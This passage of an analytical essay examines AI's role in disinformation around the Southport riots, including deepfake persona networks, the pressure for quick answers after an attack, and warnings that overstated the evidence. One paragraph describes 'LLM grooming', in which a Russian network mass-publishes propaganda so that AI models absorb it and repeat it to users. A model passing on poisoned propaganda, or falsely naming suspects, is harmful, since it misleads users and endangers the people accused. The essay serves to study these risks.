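Networks of AI personas could also get around the limited demand for false stories by making it seem that everybody agrees, since many people act when they think that others will. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found 73 TikTok accounts that posted near-identical deepfakes against the British government. One false video about a curfew had 430,000 views there, and a post about it on X had 760,000. However, these accounts attacked a government rather than a minority, and the curfew claim didn't cause a riot. It is plausible that such networks could get around limited demand, but the only evidence so far is view counts.

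The argument about better video is weaker than it first seems, because much of the material in these cases did not depend on realism. The songs after Southport and the cartoon memes in Belfast worked like posters and slogans. Nobody mistook them for evidence, and the 2023 tools were already good enough to make them. Better video should matter least at rallies and most when someone wants to frame a particular person, since viewers now miss about half of the best fakes and a forged confession can be very convincing.

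The idea of a fixed demand also has a weakness, because just after an attack many people who normally ignore rumours want to know who did it, and the police may have nothing to tell them. In those hours the first answer has a great advantage. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, written a year after Southport, argue that the platforms' slowness in curbing false stories may have contributed significantly to the violence. But a made-up name is as quick to type as to generate, so AI adds most when people want more than a name, such as a face or a recording, or when they ask a chatbot who did it.

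The AI Incident Database describes "LLM grooming", in which a Russian network publishes large amounts of propaganda so that AI models will absorb it and repeat it to their users. Users would then get the propaganda from the chatbot itself, without seeing a hostile website that they might distrust.

### Warnings that went beyond the evidence

Some accounts of these events overstate AI's role. A London School of Economics video explainer is titled *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025), although the false name came first and spread as text. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, which reports on the Turing Institute's work, describes Channel3 Now as the site that first published the name, but ISD had published its account of the X post within two days of the attack. A reader of either would reasonably think that AI had started the riots.

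Stockwell's examples of the danger are real, and he also describes uses of AI that could help in a crisis, including chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. But a phrase like "contributed to" can describe both a cartoon that a few rioters laughed at and a false identification that sent a woman into hiding. Counting each as one crisis makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

Exaggerated warnings make people doubt genuine recordings, and can turn attention away from the police, politicians and neighbours whose decisions do more to determine whether an attack happens. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made the same complaint about the theory that Russia was behind Southport. Understating the problem is harmful too. The estimates from 2023 and 2024 should carry less weight every year, because when Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote, chatbots did not name suspects to large audiences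 and few people could clone a colleague's voice.

Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether false accusations against local people, or attacks on them, rose first in countries where image, video and voice generators were released first. Companies often release these tools in some countries months before others. Fakes about national politics cross borders too easily for this comparison to work well. It would work better for forged recordings of a teacher, shopkeeper or imam, because somebody nearby usually has to make them.
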